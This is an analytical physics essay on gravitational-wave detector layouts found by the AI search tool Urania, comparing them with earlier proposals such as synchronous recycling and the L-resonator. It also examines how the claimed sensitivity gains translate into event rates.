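If the short distances at the corner suit the carrier, the plus sign applies to the carrier and the minus sign to the signal. With $T_c=0.048$ and Advanced LIGO's $T_i=0.014$, the combined mirror lets out 0.017% of the carrier on each round trip but 69% of the signal. The carrier therefore builds up while the signal leaves quickly. Advanced LIGO achieves the same combination with separate mirrors.

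Krenn and colleagues also count one fewer degree of freedom to control than in a Michelson interferometer. A degree of freedom here is a length that feedback systems must hold steady to within a tiny fraction of a wavelength. Having one recycling mirror instead of two would explain the difference.

The third claimed benefit is weaker lasers. The broadband design uses two 36 W lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152 W laser. Krenn and colleagues attribute this to pumping the arms through their highly reflective ends, but low losses seem to matter more. In a steady state, a laser only has to replace the light that its arm loses. If an arm held 3 MW, as in Voyager, 36 W could replace a loss of at most 12 parts per million per round trip. The search assumes that each mirror loses 5 parts per million, so the arm's two mirrors already account for 10 of these. At a loss of 50 parts per million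 per arm, each laser would need 150 W, about as much as Voyager's.

None of these benefits alone makes the detector more sensitive. When Krenn and colleagues replaced the transducer in the broadband design with Voyager's, the optical response stayed the same. That design's improvement over Voyager must therefore come mainly from the optics around the transducer.

### Keeping two lasers in step

The derivation assumed that the lasers stay exactly half a cycle apart. If the second carrier reaches the corner with a small phase error $\delta$, it becomes

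$$-Ae^{i\delta}\approx -A-i\delta A.$$

The extra term has the same form as the signal, so a drifting laser looks the same as a gravitational wave in the readout. LIGO largely avoids this problem because both arms share one laser.

Two lasers can be phase-locked by measuring the phase difference between them and continually correcting one to follow the other. The arm cavities also filter out some of the fluctuations. Even so, Krenn and colleagues say that the design would need phase-locking of exceptionally high quality, which may be difficult with current technology. The lasers would be about 5.7 km apart, at the ends of two 4 km arms, so comparing their phases would require a long and very stable optical link. The relative phase is also one more quantity to control, which may cancel the advantage of having one fewer length to control.

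The team proposes solving this by going back to one laser. A beamsplitter near the corner would divide its beam, and folding mirrors would steer the two halves into the arm cavities. The result resembles a zero-area Sagnac interferometer. A Sagnac interferometer sends two beams around the same loop in opposite directions and then recombines them. It normally also responds to rotation, in proportion to the area the loop encloses, but folding the loop back on itself can reduce that area to zero. In Urania's version, the readout would sit behind one of the steering mirrors instead of at the unused port of the input beamsplitter.

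Sagnac detectors are usually speed meters. The two beams visit the arms in opposite order, so the output depends on how much the arms change between visits, and a constant difference in length produces no signal. Krenn and colleagues noticed a hint of this behaviour in their designs, whose quantum noise does not rise without limit towards zero frequency. This came from the readout optics, and without them the designs responded like an ordinary Michelson interferometer.

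### Drever's synchronous recycling

In an appendix, Krenn and colleagues compare their transducer with two earlier proposals. The older one is synchronous recycling, which they trace to a 1983 publication by Ronald Drever, a co-founder of LIGO.

Synchronous recycling solves a problem that Drever describes in *Interferometric Detectors for Gravitational Radiation*. In ordinary arms, once the gravitational wave reverses, further round trips undo part of the signal. Synchronous recycling moves the light into the other arm at that moment. Because the wave stretches one arm while it shrinks the other, the light's phase shift keeps growing after the switch.

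*Laser-interferometric Detectors for Gravitational Wave Background at 100 MHz* (2007) describes the layout. A beamsplitter divides one laser beam, and both halves enter a single cavity through a recycling mirror. They circulate in opposite directions, leave the cavity and recombine at the beamsplitter.

The timing determines the frequency. Light takes $2L/c$ to travel out and back along an arm of length $L$, and this should be half a period of the gravitational wave, so

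$$f=\frac{c}{4L}.$$

According to *Resonant speed meter for gravitational wave detection* (2008), the L-shaped version also responds at odd multiples of this frequency, while the signal cancels at even multiples. *Search for a stochastic background of 100-MHz gravitational waves with laser interferometers* (2008) reports a pair of small detectors built in this arrangement with a 75 cm baseline, for which the formula gives 100 MHz.

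### Zhang's detector for colliding neutron stars

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) made the more recent proposal in *A Gravitational Wave Detector for Post-Merger Neutron Stars*, which *Physical Review X* published in 2023. They wanted to detect the gravitational waves that the remnant emits after two neutron stars merge, which are mostly between 2 and 4 kHz.

Conventional detectors have limited sensitivity at these frequencies even with perfect lasers and more squeezing. Their arm cavities hardly amplify fast signals, so a 3 kHz signal is still weak when it leaves the arms, and it then loses some of its light in the signal-recycling cavity. Turning the signal-recycling mirror into a stronger resonator does not remove this loss. Longer arms do not help because the resulting limit on high-frequency sensitivity does not depend on arm length.

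Zhang and colleagues get around the limit by amplifying the signal before it reaches the lossy signal-recycling cavity. Their "L-resonator" is a single cavity bent around a corner mirror, with an end mirror on each arm and no inner mirrors. The laser light resonates in it as usual, and the signal resonates at $c/4L$. At that frequency the response is $4/T$ times that of a conventional detector, where $T$ is the transmission of the corner mirror, or about 286 times for $T=0.014$. The limit set by losses in the signal-recycling cavity improves by the same factor. Other losses then limit the sensitivity, mainly the 3.5% of light lost on the way to the photodetector.

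They worked out a design with 25 km arms, for which $c/4L$ is 3 kHz. Its calculated sensitivity there is 3.5 times that of a 20 km version of Cosmic Explorer, a planned American detector, tuned for the same signals. The extra arm length alone would improve sensitivity by a factor of only about 1.25. In simulated populations of merging neutron stars, the signal-to-noise ratio after the merger was 1.7 to 4 times as high as in other planned detectors. The design would detect roughly one to ten post-merger signals a year, depending on how often neutron stars merge and how stiff their matter is.

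The trade-off is a weaker response at low frequencies, where noise from the optics near the corner becomes important. But unlike synchronous recycling, the design keeps some response down to zero frequency.

Zhang and colleagues first describe the L-resonator with two lasers, one for each port of the corner mirror. For a practical detector they prefer one laser and a beamsplitter, and Krenn and colleagues suggest the same solution for Urania's transducer.

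Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and control scheme for the inteferometer configuration with an L-shaped resonator*, examined how to control the single-laser version. It has five relevant lengths, like LIGO, but only four need control because the arm-length difference and the path difference near the beamsplitter affect slow changes in the light only through their sum. In a simulation, the detector's output stayed the same even when the uncontrolled combination of these two lengths was off by millimetres.

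The L-shaped detector would need a different control system. LIGO monitors its signal-recycling cavity with extra light at shifted frequencies, which reaches the dark port because the paths near the beamsplitter differ slightly in length. In the L-shaped detector this light cancels at the dark port regardless of the path lengths, as in a Sagnac interferometer, so Guo and colleagues add another laser on that side. A later paper, *Merging L-shaped resonator with Michelson configuration for kilohertz gravitational-wave detection* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), keeps the usual control scheme by replacing each arm cavity of a Michelson interferometer with an L-shaped resonator. This raises the peak sensitivity by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the detector cannot detect low-frequency waves at all.

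### What is new in Urania's version

The layouts look alike but respond to different frequencies:

| Layout | How light enters | Where the response is strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIGO Voyager | One laser, split at the corner | Low frequencies |
| Drever's synchronous recycling | One laser, split and sent both ways around one cavity | $c/4L$, with none at zero frequency |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two lasers or one split laser, through the corner mirror | $c/4L$, with a little at zero frequency |
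| Urania's transducer | Two lasers, through the far ends of the arms | Low frequencies, as in Voyager |

The L shape in Urania's designs cannot serve the purpose that Drever and Zhang had in mind, because even with 4 km arms, the longest that the search allows, $c/4L$ is about 19 kHz, far above the highest target frequency of 5 kHz. The inner mirrors in Urania's designs let the corner beamsplitter trap the carrier and release the signal at low frequencies, whereas Zhang's single bent cavity suppresses low-frequency signals.

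The idea of joining two arms at a reflective corner is at least four decades old, and Zhang and colleagues had already proposed pumping such a detector with two lasers. The claim in Krenn and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract that the best designs have "entirely new physics ideas at their core" is therefore too strong for the transducer. Caltech Experimental Gravity's history of detector layouts exaggerates the contrast with earlier designs because it credits Drever only with arm cavities and omits Zhang's design.

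Neither earlier proposal combines pumping through the far ends, a separate cavity in each arm and one closed port. The supernova and neutron-star designs depart further by using their open ports to supply other parts of the detector with power from the carrier, which LIGO's operators try to keep away from the readout.

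## The broadband, supernova and neutron-star designs

Krenn and colleagues simplified three of Urania's designs by hand: a broadband detector, one for supernovae (exploding stars), and one for the signals that follow the merger of two neutron stars. All three use the L-shaped transducer and differ mainly in the optics beyond its corner beamsplitter.

| | Broadband | Supernova | Neutron-star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
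| Target band | 20 to 5000 Hz | 200 to 1000 Hz | 800 to 3000 Hz |
| Where the lasers enter | Far ends of both arms | Far ends of both arms | One enters through the end recycling mirror |
| Outputs at the corner | One closed, one open | Both open | Both open |
| Cavity with 10 g mirrors | None | 17 m long | Short |
| Filter cavity | 3 km long | 700 m long | 100 m long |

Ten grams is the lightest mirror that the search allows, so even lighter mirrors might have done better in the simulation.

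### The broadband design

Two 36 W lasers power the arms, and the signal leaves through the open output of the 4.8% corner beamsplitter. Faraday isolators direct it into the 3 km filter cavity and then to the homodyne readout. Vacuum with 10 decibels of squeezing enters the interferometer through the same output.

The filter cavity improves the detector by keeping radiation-pressure noise out of the readout and by returning a little light to the arms, where the light acts as a weak spring on the mirrors.

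**Ponderomotive squeezing.** In the earlier formula for the outgoing phase quadrature, $b_p=a_p-Ka_a+\text{signal}$, the middle term is the radiation-pressure noise, and $K$ measures how strongly the light moves the mirrors. The amplitude quadrature comes out unchanged, so $b_a=a_a$. With ordinary vacuum coming in, the noise power in the phase quadrature rises from 1 to $1+K^2$. But the extra noise is a copy of the fluctuations in $b_a$, so some mixture of the two quadratures is quieter than ordinary vacuum. The noise power of the quietest mixture is

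$$\left(\sqrt{1+K^2/4}-K/2\right)^2.$$

This is 0.38 for $K=1$ and 0.09 for $K=3$, equivalent to about 4 and 10 decibels of squeezing. The moving mirrors squeeze the light without a crystal, which physicists call ponderomotive squeezing. According to *Squeezed states of light and their applications in laser interferometers* (2016), Braginsky and Manukin described the underlying effect in 1967, and Vyatchanin and Matsko worked out in 1993 that it squeezes light. Ponderomotive squeezing can only help against radiation-pressure noise, so reducing shot noise still takes a separate squeezer, which the broadband design has.

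**Variational readout.** This is the name for cancelling radiation-pressure noise at the readout by measuring a mixture of the two quadratures. At an angle $\zeta$ from the amplitude quadrature, the mixture is

$$b_a\cos\zeta+b_p\sin\zeta=\sin\zeta\left[\text{signal}+a_p+(\cot\zeta-K)\,a_a\right].$$

If $\cot\zeta=K$, the last term vanishes and only shot noise remains. The quietest mixture is at a slightly different angle, but it also contains less of the signal. For $K=1$, the best angle is 45 degrees and the quietest mixture is at 32 degrees. According to *Quantum noise in gravitational-wave interferometers*, choosing $\cot\zeta=K$ can remove the amplitude fluctuations at every frequency if the readout angle follows $K$ as the frequency changes.

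The filter cavity varies the angle. *Quantum Limits of Interferometer Topologies for Gravitational Radiation Detection* (2013), which Adhikari co-wrote, explains that such a cavity works in the same way as the one LIGO uses for squeezed vacuum, except that it filters the outgoing light. Suppose the cavity has a half-linewidth $\gamma$, and its resonance is offset from the carrier by the same amount. It then rotates the quadratures at signal frequency $f$ by an angle $\alpha$, with

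$$\tan\alpha=\frac{2\gamma^2}{f^2}.$$

The rotation is nearly 90 degrees at very low frequencies and close to zero at high ones. The readout needs $\tan\alpha=K$. If the arms respond equally well at all these frequencies, $K$ also falls as $1/f^2$, because a free mirror moves less when the force on it varies faster. A single cavity can therefore provide the required rotation over the whole band if $\gamma$ is about 0.7 times the frequency at which $K=1$. For example, a 3 km cavity with a 1% input mirror has a half-linewidth of 40 Hz and would suit a detector with $K=1$ at 56 Hz.

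Kimble, Levin and colleagues had already worked out most of this in *Conversion of conventional gravitational-wave interferometers into QND interferometers* (2000). Their interferometer needed two filter cavities because its arms respond less well above 100 Hz, which makes $K$ fall more steeply there. They recommended making the cavities about as long as the arms, since light in a longer cavity bounces off the mirrors less often and loses less power. They also combined variational readout with squeezed vacuum at a fixed angle, and assumed 10 decibels of squeezing. Their design is close to Urania's broadband design, apart from the transducer and the light returning to the arms.

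### How much variational readout can gain

If no light is lost, variational readout leaves a noise power of $h_{\text{SQL}}^2/(2K)$, which keeps falling as the laser power rises.

Losses limit this gain. For $K=3$, the best readout angle reduces the signal to about a third of its amplitude, or a tenth of its power. The shot noise shrinks by the same factor, but the vacuum fluctuations that replace lost light do not. A 1% loss therefore does as much harm as a 10% loss would in an ordinary readout.

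Kimble and colleagues calculated a noise of 0.18 times the standard quantum limit for 10 decibels of squeezing and a total loss of 1%, compared with about 0.3 times the limit for squeezing the input alone. With 200 kg mirrors and 4 km arms, the noise at 100 Hz would be about $1.5\times10^{-25}$ per root hertz, compared with $2.6\times10^{-25}$ for squeezing the input alone.

The advantage shrinks as the losses grow. Let $s$ be the noise power of the squeezed vacuum (0.1 for 10 decibels) and $\epsilon$ the fraction of light lost on the way to the readout. For small losses, the noise power in units of $h_{\text{SQL}}^2$ is approximately

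$$\frac12\left[\frac{s+\epsilon}{K}+sK\right]\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12\left[\frac{s+\epsilon}{K}+\epsilon K\right]$$

for input squeezing with a filter cavity and for squeezing with variational readout, respectively. The two are equal when $\epsilon=s$, a loss of 10%. That is roughly the readout loss that Bai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2019), in *A phase-sensitive optomechanical amplifier for quantum noise reduction in laser interferometers*, considered possible for Voyager. Krenn and colleagues assume a loss of only 5 parts per million at each optic and list no separate loss for the readout. This assumption favours the broadband design over the Voyager baseline.

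There is good evidence that the simulated design works this way. Krenn and colleagues used Finesse to simulate sending a weak laser into the design's dark port and varied the laser's amplitude and phase. Very little of the amplitude variation reached the readout at any frequency, as expected with variational readout.

At very low frequencies, the design's response to gravitational waves drops to zero while the quantum noise at the readout stays finite, because the readout measures almost only the amplitude quadrature, which contains neither the signal nor the extra phase noise. This also explains why the design resembles a speed meter, as Krenn and colleagues noticed. The strain sensitivity still gets worse toward zero frequency because the vacuum fluctuations that replace lost light keep the noise above a certain level. Without losses, the signal and the noise would shrink together and the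 sensitivity would level off.

### The weak optical spring

In the original form of variational readout, all the light from the filter cavity goes to the readout. In the broadband design, a Faraday isolator sends a small part of this light back into the interferometer, creating a weak optical spring.

Light can act as a spring in a single cavity. If the cavity is slightly off resonance, the power inside depends on its length. Suppose the power falls when the end mirror moves outward. The light then pushes the mirror less, and the mirror's suspension pulls it back. If the mirror moves inward, the power rises and the light pushes it out again.

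These springs can be surprisingly stiff. In the earlier example, with an input transmission of 1.4% and a phase of 0.01 radians, the power gain falls at a rate of 12,600 per radian. At a wavelength of 2 µm, one watt shining into this cavity gives a stiffness of

$$k=\frac{2}{c}\times12{,}600\times\frac{4\pi}{\lambda}\times1\ \text{W}\approx530\ \text{N/m}.$$

A 10 g mirror on this spring would swing at 37 Hz, and a 200 kg mirror at 0.26 Hz. The frequency grows with the square root of the power, so 100 watts would raise these values to about 370 Hz and 2.6 Hz.

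A detector can use the resonance to increase its signal. Compared with free mirrors, mirrors on a spring with resonance frequency $f_s$ respond to a gravitational wave by a factor of

$$\frac{f^2}{|f_s^2-f^2|}.$$

At 90% of the resonance frequency the response is 4.3 times as large, but at half the resonance frequency it is a third as large.

The spring improves sensitivity because it amplifies the signal more than the noise. In *Signal recycled laser-interferometer gravitational-wave detectors as optical springs*, Buonanno and Chen found that a signal-recycling mirror can create such a spring in LIGO's layout. The spring amplifies the signal near the resonances without strongly affecting the quantum noise at the output. They trace this way of beating the standard quantum limit to the "optical bar" detectors proposed by Braginsky, Khalili and colleagues.

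The spring is also unstable. Light takes time to build up in a cavity, so its force lags behind the mirror's motion and feeds energy into it, which makes the swing grow. Buonanno and Chen showed that a feedback system could suppress this instability without reducing the detector's sensitivity.

In the broadband design, the filter cavity and the isolator probably create the spring as follows. When an arm changes length, the phase of its light changes, and the filter cavity rotates part of that change into the amplitude quadrature. Back in the arms, this light combines with the carrier and slightly raises or lowers the pressure on the mirrors, so the force depends on the mirrors' positions.

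Krenn and colleagues report that the spring improves the quantum-limited sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4, compared with a filter cavity that returns no light. Lossless variational readout alone would need twice as much power in the arms to achieve the same gain.

### The "Russian" idea

Quanta Magazine reports that Adhikari's team spent months figuring out how one of the designs worked. The design had an extra 3 km ring between the interferometer and the detector, and the team concluded that it probably relied on theoretical principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. The article does not name the principles.

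The 3 km ring matches the broadband design's filter cavity, so the Quanta article is almost certainly describing variational readout. Kimble and colleagues credit the idea to Vyatchanin, Matsko and Zubova, who developed it in the early 1990s. They had no practical way to vary the readout angle with frequency, so they proposed varying it over time. That suits a signal whose shape and arrival time are known in advance, which is rarely true of gravitational waves. Kimble and colleagues added the filter cavities that made the idea usable in a detector. The optical spring also has Russian roots, but it fits the article less well because experimenters have built optical springs, and Quanta says that no one had pursued the principles it describes experimentally.

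The idea was better known than that account suggests. Three of the five researchers behind the filter-cavity version, including Kip Thorne, worked at Caltech, where Adhikari works now, and Caltech Experimental Gravity lists their paper in its history of detector layouts. In 2000, Kimble and colleagues warned that nobody had yet seen ponderomotive squeezing in a laboratory, but *Squeezed states of light and their applications in laser interferometers* reports that experimenters have since observed it. Urania's contribution was to find the method without instructions to look for it and to combine it with a spring.

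Caltech Experimental Gravity explains the broadband design differently, saying that an internal form of signal recycling creates "negative dispersion", a frequency-dependent delay that partly cancels the delay in the arms and widens the detector's band. The simulations support variational readout more directly, because the design gains most at low frequencies, whereas a wider band would mainly help at high ones.

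### The supernova design

In the supernova design, the carrier and the signal leave through both outputs of the corner beamsplitter and enter a ring cavity. The ring contains a 700 m filter cavity and a 17 m cavity between two 10 g mirrors. It sends the signal back into the interferometer, so the light repeatedly affects the small mirrors and the arms.

The small mirrors matter because weak variations in the light can move them a long way. If the light's power varies by one milliwatt at 500 Hz, the force varies by $2P/c$, or $6.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. A free 10 g mirror then moves by

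$$\frac{6.7\times10^{-12}}{0.01\times(2\pi\times500)^2}\approx7\times10^{-17}\ \text{m}.$$

That is about 17 times the change that a fairly strong gravitational wave causes in LIGO's arm length. The moving mirror changes the phase of the light it reflects, and this phase change can be much larger than the amplitude change that set the mirror moving. Physicists call this optomechanical amplification.

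Bai and colleagues, including Adhikari, had proposed such an amplifier before the work on Urania. They placed it between an interferometer's output and the readout. A beamsplitter mixes the signal with a strong second laser beam, the pump, and divides the light between two triangular cavities with light mirrors. A second beamsplitter recombines the light and separates most of the pump from the signal. In a simple approximation, the gain is

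$$G\approx\left(\frac{0.01}{T}\right)\left(\frac{30\ \text{g}}{m}\right)\left(\frac{P}{40\ \text{kW}}\right)\left(\frac{1.5\ \text{kHz}}{f}\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is the transmission of each cavity's input mirror, $m$ the mass of each small mirror and $P$ the power in each cavity. With 10 g mirrors and the other values as given, the gain would be about 170 at 200 Hz, 27 at 500 Hz and 7 at 1000 Hz.

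An amplifier after the interferometer does not improve the signal relative to noise that arrives with it, because it amplifies both equally. It only protects the signal from later losses. If $s$ is the noise power before the amplifier and $\epsilon$ the loss after it, the noise power relative to the signal falls from $s+\epsilon$ to

$$s+\frac{\epsilon}{G^2}.$$

For $s=\epsilon=0.1$ and $G=10$, the noise power falls from 0.2 to 0.101, which improves the sensitivity by a factor of 1.4. Increasing the gain further would add little. With their full list of noise sources, Bai and colleagues found a modest improvement in Voyager's sensitivity, mainly between 50 and 500 Hz.

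The same benefit cannot explain much of the supernova design's performance, because Urania's model contains so little loss for an amplifier to overcome. The main difference is that Urania placed the small mirrors inside a loop that returns light to the arms, so they become part of an optical spring.

Krenn and colleagues tested the effect of radiation pressure by setting every mirror's mass to infinity in Finesse, so that the light could no longer move the mirrors. The gravitational wave could still produce a signal because Finesse represents the wave as a change in the distances between the optics, not as a force on them. With ordinary masses, the signal was about a thousand times stronger than with infinite ones, but the quantum noise was only slightly greater.

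The thousandfold difference in sensitivity is between Urania's design and the same design without radiation pressure. Its improvement over Voyager is much smaller. Urania never optimised the design's settings for operation without radiation pressure. The test also fixes all the mirrors, including the heavy ones in the arms. Fixing only the two 10 g mirrors would show more clearly how much they contribute.

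The general theory of optical springs suggests why the noise grows much less than the signal. Vacuum fluctuations enter the detector from outside. If no light is lost, radiation pressure can amplify them in one quadrature only by reducing them in another. The signal arises and builds up inside the loop, and it need not come out in the noisiest quadrature. A readout at a suitable angle can therefore pick up a much larger signal with little extra noise. The 700 m filter cavity helps by aligning the frequency-dependent squeezing angle with the signal's phase.

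Krenn and colleagues do not derive the thousandfold gain from a formula. A single undamped spring could amplify the signal that much only within about 0.05% of its resonance frequency, so some combination of the ring, the small mirrors and the filter cavity probably spreads the amplification over the band. Caltech Experimental Gravity attributes the design's success to several internal cavities that suppress radiation-pressure noise. Noise suppression may be part of the explanation, but the infinite-mass test shows that the signal is also so strong because of the light's pressure on the mirrors.

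### The neutron-star design

Krenn and colleagues call this the least intuitive of the three designs. One of its lasers shines through the end recycling mirror rather than the far end of an arm, so its light reaches the arms through the recycling optics. The carrier that leaves the corner powers a short external cavity with 10 g mirrors. This cavity and a 100 m filter cavity together resonantly amplify the signal in the target band.

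Moving mirrors are less useful at these frequencies because, for the same force, a free mirror moves 225 times less at 3000 Hz than at 200 Hz. With 10 g mirrors and the other values Bai and colleagues give, their amplifier would stop amplifying at about 2600 Hz. A resonance can make up for this.

One possibility is a stiffer optical spring. A 10 g mirror needs a spring stiffness of about 1.6 million newtons per metre to resonate at 2000 Hz. The cavity in the earlier example would need 3 kW of incoming light to provide that, but the search allows at most 200 W per laser. Reducing the input mirror's transmission tenfold, to 0.14%, and moving the cavity closer to resonance by the same factor together make the spring a hundred times stiffer per watt, so 30 W would be enough.

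But the light must also build up and drain away quickly enough to follow the signal. With the less transparent mirror, a 17 m cavity has a half-linewidth of about 980 Hz, which is too narrow for a 2000 Hz signal, while a 5 m cavity has one of about 3300 Hz. This may be one reason the design needs a short cavity, although these figures are only illustrative.

The filter cavity can provide another resonance. A 100 m cavity resonates at optical frequencies 1.5 MHz apart. Shifting one of its mirrors by 1.3 nanometres moves these resonances by 2000 Hz, so the cavity can favour a signal sideband over the carrier. With an input transmission of 0.4%, the resonance would be about 1000 Hz wide, enough to cover a good part of the target band. Krenn and colleagues do not say how much of the amplification comes from this cavity and how much from the small mirrors. They also ran the infinite-mass test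 on this design, but the thousandfold figure they report is for the supernova detector.

Krenn and colleagues base their main sensitivity comparison for this band on the original, complicated design. The simplified version they explain is half as sensitive.

### Known techniques and new combinations

The three designs mostly use known techniques. Variational readout and filter cavities were about two decades old when Urania used them. Optical springs are at least as old, and physicists have demonstrated them. *Double optical spring enhancement for gravitational wave detectors* (2008) credits Somiya and colleagues with experimentally confirming the spring that Buonanno and Chen predicted. It also proposes using two carriers with different polarisations to create two springs in one detector. *Observation of an Optical Spring in a Robustly Controlled Signal-Recycled Michelson Interferometer*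 (2025) reported a spring in a small-scale interferometer with a layout similar to LIGO's.

Krenn and colleagues claim novelty mainly for the supernova design, which they call "a new generalization of optical springs". They compare it with springs in LIGO's standard layout, and the ring with a light cavity inside it does look new by that comparison.

Some earlier designs are closer to Urania, though. Kimble and colleagues mention plans by Braginsky, Gorodetsky and Khalili to transfer a gravitational-wave signal to a single small mirror through the pressure of light and measure that mirror's motion locally. *Quantum variational measurement and the "optical lever" intracavity topology of gravitational-wave detectors* develops a related design with a mirror of about 1 g, several kilowatts of light in a local cavity and a kilometre-scale filter cavity. The predicted sensitivity is about ten times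 better than the standard quantum limit. Earlier work had therefore already combined very light mirrors, strong light and a long filter cavity. Urania's contribution is how it connects them, with the carrier from the L-shaped transducer powering the small mirrors and a ring returning the signal to the arms.

The broadband design is the best understood because a detailed theory describes its parts and the simulated response agrees with that theory. The infinite-mass test identifies the cause of the amplification in the supernova design, but a full explanation would also have to predict how the gain varies with frequency. Nobody has explained what the neutron-star design gains from a laser at the recycling mirror, or how the parts that Krenn and colleagues removed made the original twice as sensitive as the simplified version. They did not simplify any of the designs for 10 to 30 Hz in the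 same way, so it is unclear whether those designs use the same techniques.

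## How large the predicted gains are

For each of the four target bands, Krenn and colleagues compare Urania's best design with Voyager. They divide Voyager's strain sensitivity by that of the new design, so a gain of 4 means the new detector would have a quarter of the noise relative to the signal. The table gives each design's largest gain anywhere in its band. The calculations include quantum and laser noise but leave out thermal and seismic noise.

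| Band | Intended source | Largest gain over re-optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 5000 Hz (broadband) | Merging black holes and other common sources | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 10 to 30 Hz | Merging black holes left by the first stars | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 200 to 1000 Hz | Supernovae | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 800 to 3000 Hz | Neutron stars during and after a merger | 5.3 | 9.0 |

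Astronomers could also use the mergers at 10 to 30 Hz as "dark sirens" to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Merging black holes normally give off no light, but astronomers can work out their distance from the strength of their gravitational waves. They can then compare that distance with how fast galaxies in the same direction are receding.

Nobody has yet detected gravitational waves from a supernova, and theorists are still working out what the signal should look like. A detection could help explain how heavy elements form. The signal that follows a neutron-star merger is also unexplored. It would carry information about extremely dense matter, perhaps including quark-gluon plasma, in which protons and neutrons have broken into their constituents.

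### Why the two comparisons differ

The gain over the original Voyager comes from both a new layout and settings specialised for one band, while the gain over the re-optimised version should come from the layout alone.

Dividing the larger gain by the smaller gives a rough idea of how much the settings matter, since the two gains may peak at different frequencies. The ratio is 4.3 for the 10 to 30 Hz band but only 1.25 for the supernova band. The low-frequency design has the largest gain in the table, 9.5, but the smallest gain from its layout.

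Settings matter even in the broadband case, where the gain drops from 6.8 to 4.2, although Voyager's designers targeted the same frequency range. One likely reason is that the optimisation included only quantum and laser noise, while Voyager's designers also had to deal with heat, ground motion and the practicalities of running the instrument.

### Peak gains and average gains

A design can have a high peak gain but a low average gain if it is much more sensitive than Voyager at one frequency and no better at most others. The best supernova design has a peak gain of 4.0 over Voyager, but its average gain across its band is only 1.6. The best post-merger design has a peak gain of 5.3 and an average gain of 4.1, so it must be much more sensitive than Voyager over most of its band.

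The supernova gain might come from only a narrow part of the band. If a detector were four times as sensitive as the baseline over a third of the band and equally sensitive elsewhere, averaging the logarithms, as Urania's loss function does, would give a gain of $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$. With an ordinary average, a fourfold improvement over just a fifth of the band would give the same gain.

Krenn and colleagues summarise their results as a three- to fivefold improvement in the target bands. The peak gains over the re-optimised Voyager are within that range in three of the bands, but the 2.2-fold gain in the 10 to 30 Hz band and the supernova design's average gain are not.

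They give no average for the broadband design but note that its gains are mostly at low frequencies. That would help with heavy black holes and could give earlier warning of neutron-star mergers. Two neutron stars of 1.4 solar masses each merge about 54 seconds after their signal passes 30 Hz, but about 160 seconds after it passes 20 Hz. A detector that could recognise the signal at 20 Hz instead of 30 Hz would give telescopes over a minute and a half more to find the source before the merger.

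### From sensitivity to event rates

Small gains in sensitivity can add many events because a more sensitive detector reaches farther in every direction. Caltech Experimental Gravity starts from the standard formula for the signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$:

$$\rho^2 = 4\int_0^\infty \frac{|h(f)|^2}{S_h(f)}\,df.$$

Here $h(f)$ is the strength of the signal at frequency $f$, and $S_h(f)$ is the square of the strain sensitivity. A detector measures the amplitude of a gravitational wave, which is inversely proportional to distance. (The brightness of a star, by comparison, falls with the square of the distance.) If a new design improves the sensitivity by a factor $g$ at every frequency in the signal, a source $g$ times as far away produces the same $\rho$ as before. The volume within reach then grows by

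$$\frac{V_{\text{new}}}{V_{\text{old}}} = g^3.$$

If the sources are spread evenly through space, the number of detectable events grows as the cube of the average gain. The rounded gains give $1.6^3 \approx 4.1$ for the supernova design and $4.1^3 \approx 68.9$ for the post-merger design. Krenn and colleagues give 3.8 and 68.7, which correspond to unrounded gains of about 1.56 and 4.096.

The supernova figure is doubtful because galaxies are spread unevenly through the nearby universe. Kuthunur's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (2025) repeats it as a potential quadrupling of detectable events. But supernova signals are weak, and detectors of this kind can expect to pick up ordinary supernovae only in and around our own galaxy. If a detector's reach grew from 300,000 to 470,000 light-years, a factor of 1.56, it would detect hardly any more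 supernovae. Its original reach already covered the Milky Way and its two largest satellite galaxies, and the next large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light-years away.

The cube law also holds only if the gain is the same at every frequency in the signal. A supernova signal would be detectable in 64 times the volume if it were concentrated where the design has its peak gain of 4.0, but there would be no improvement if it were concentrated where the design is no better than Voyager. The average gain is a poor guide to either case. The gain is more even for post-merger signals, but Zhang and colleagues put most of these between 2 and 4 kHz, and Urania's target band ends at 3 kHz.

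### What a 68.7-fold rate means

Multiplying the event rate by a large factor can still yield few events if the starting rate is close to zero. Krenn and colleagues publish no absolute rates, but a rough estimate is possible.

Suppose that the re-optimised Voyager could detect post-merger signals out to 40 megaparsecs (130 million light-years), about the distance of the neutron-star merger that LIGO and Virgo observed in 2017. Suppose also that 100 such mergers happen each year in every cubic gigaparsec. The volume within reach is

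$$\frac{4\pi}{3}\times(0.04)^3 \approx 2.7\times10^{-4}\ \text{cubic gigaparsecs},$$

so the detector would pick up 0.027 signals a year, or one every 37 years. Multiplying by 68.7 gives 1.8 a year. That would turn an observation expected once in several decades into a regular one.

If mergers are ten times rarer, the same factor raises the rate from one post-merger signal in about 370 years to one in five and a half years, so the detector might run for years without detecting any. Both assumptions in this estimate are illustrative, and the reach matters most because the rate depends on its cube.

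The factor of 68.7 also applies to the original, complicated design. The simplified version that Krenn and colleagues explain is half as sensitive. If this is true across the band, its gain in volume is one-eighth as large, a factor of about 8.6. In the first example above, it would detect about one signal every four years.

### How far away black holes could be

For merging black holes, Krenn and colleagues calculated the reach directly instead of cubing an average. They give the distance as a redshift $z$, which measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched the waves on their way to Earth, so the signal arrives at its original frequency divided by $1+z$.

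For pairs of equally heavy black holes, the best broadband design reaches farther than Voyager mainly when the black holes are below 70 solar masses. The best 10 to 30 Hz design extends the reach for heavier black holes.

Signal frequency may explain why the two designs suit different sources. Two black holes of 70 solar masses each spiral inwards until their signal reaches about 31 Hz, then merge in a final burst at up to roughly 120 Hz. At $z=5$ these frequencies arrive as 5 Hz and 20 Hz, so nearly the whole signal lies below the broadband design's target range. The signal from the same pair at a small redshift would be well within that range. The broadband design's expected advantage for heavy black holes therefore shrinks for the heaviest and most distant ones.

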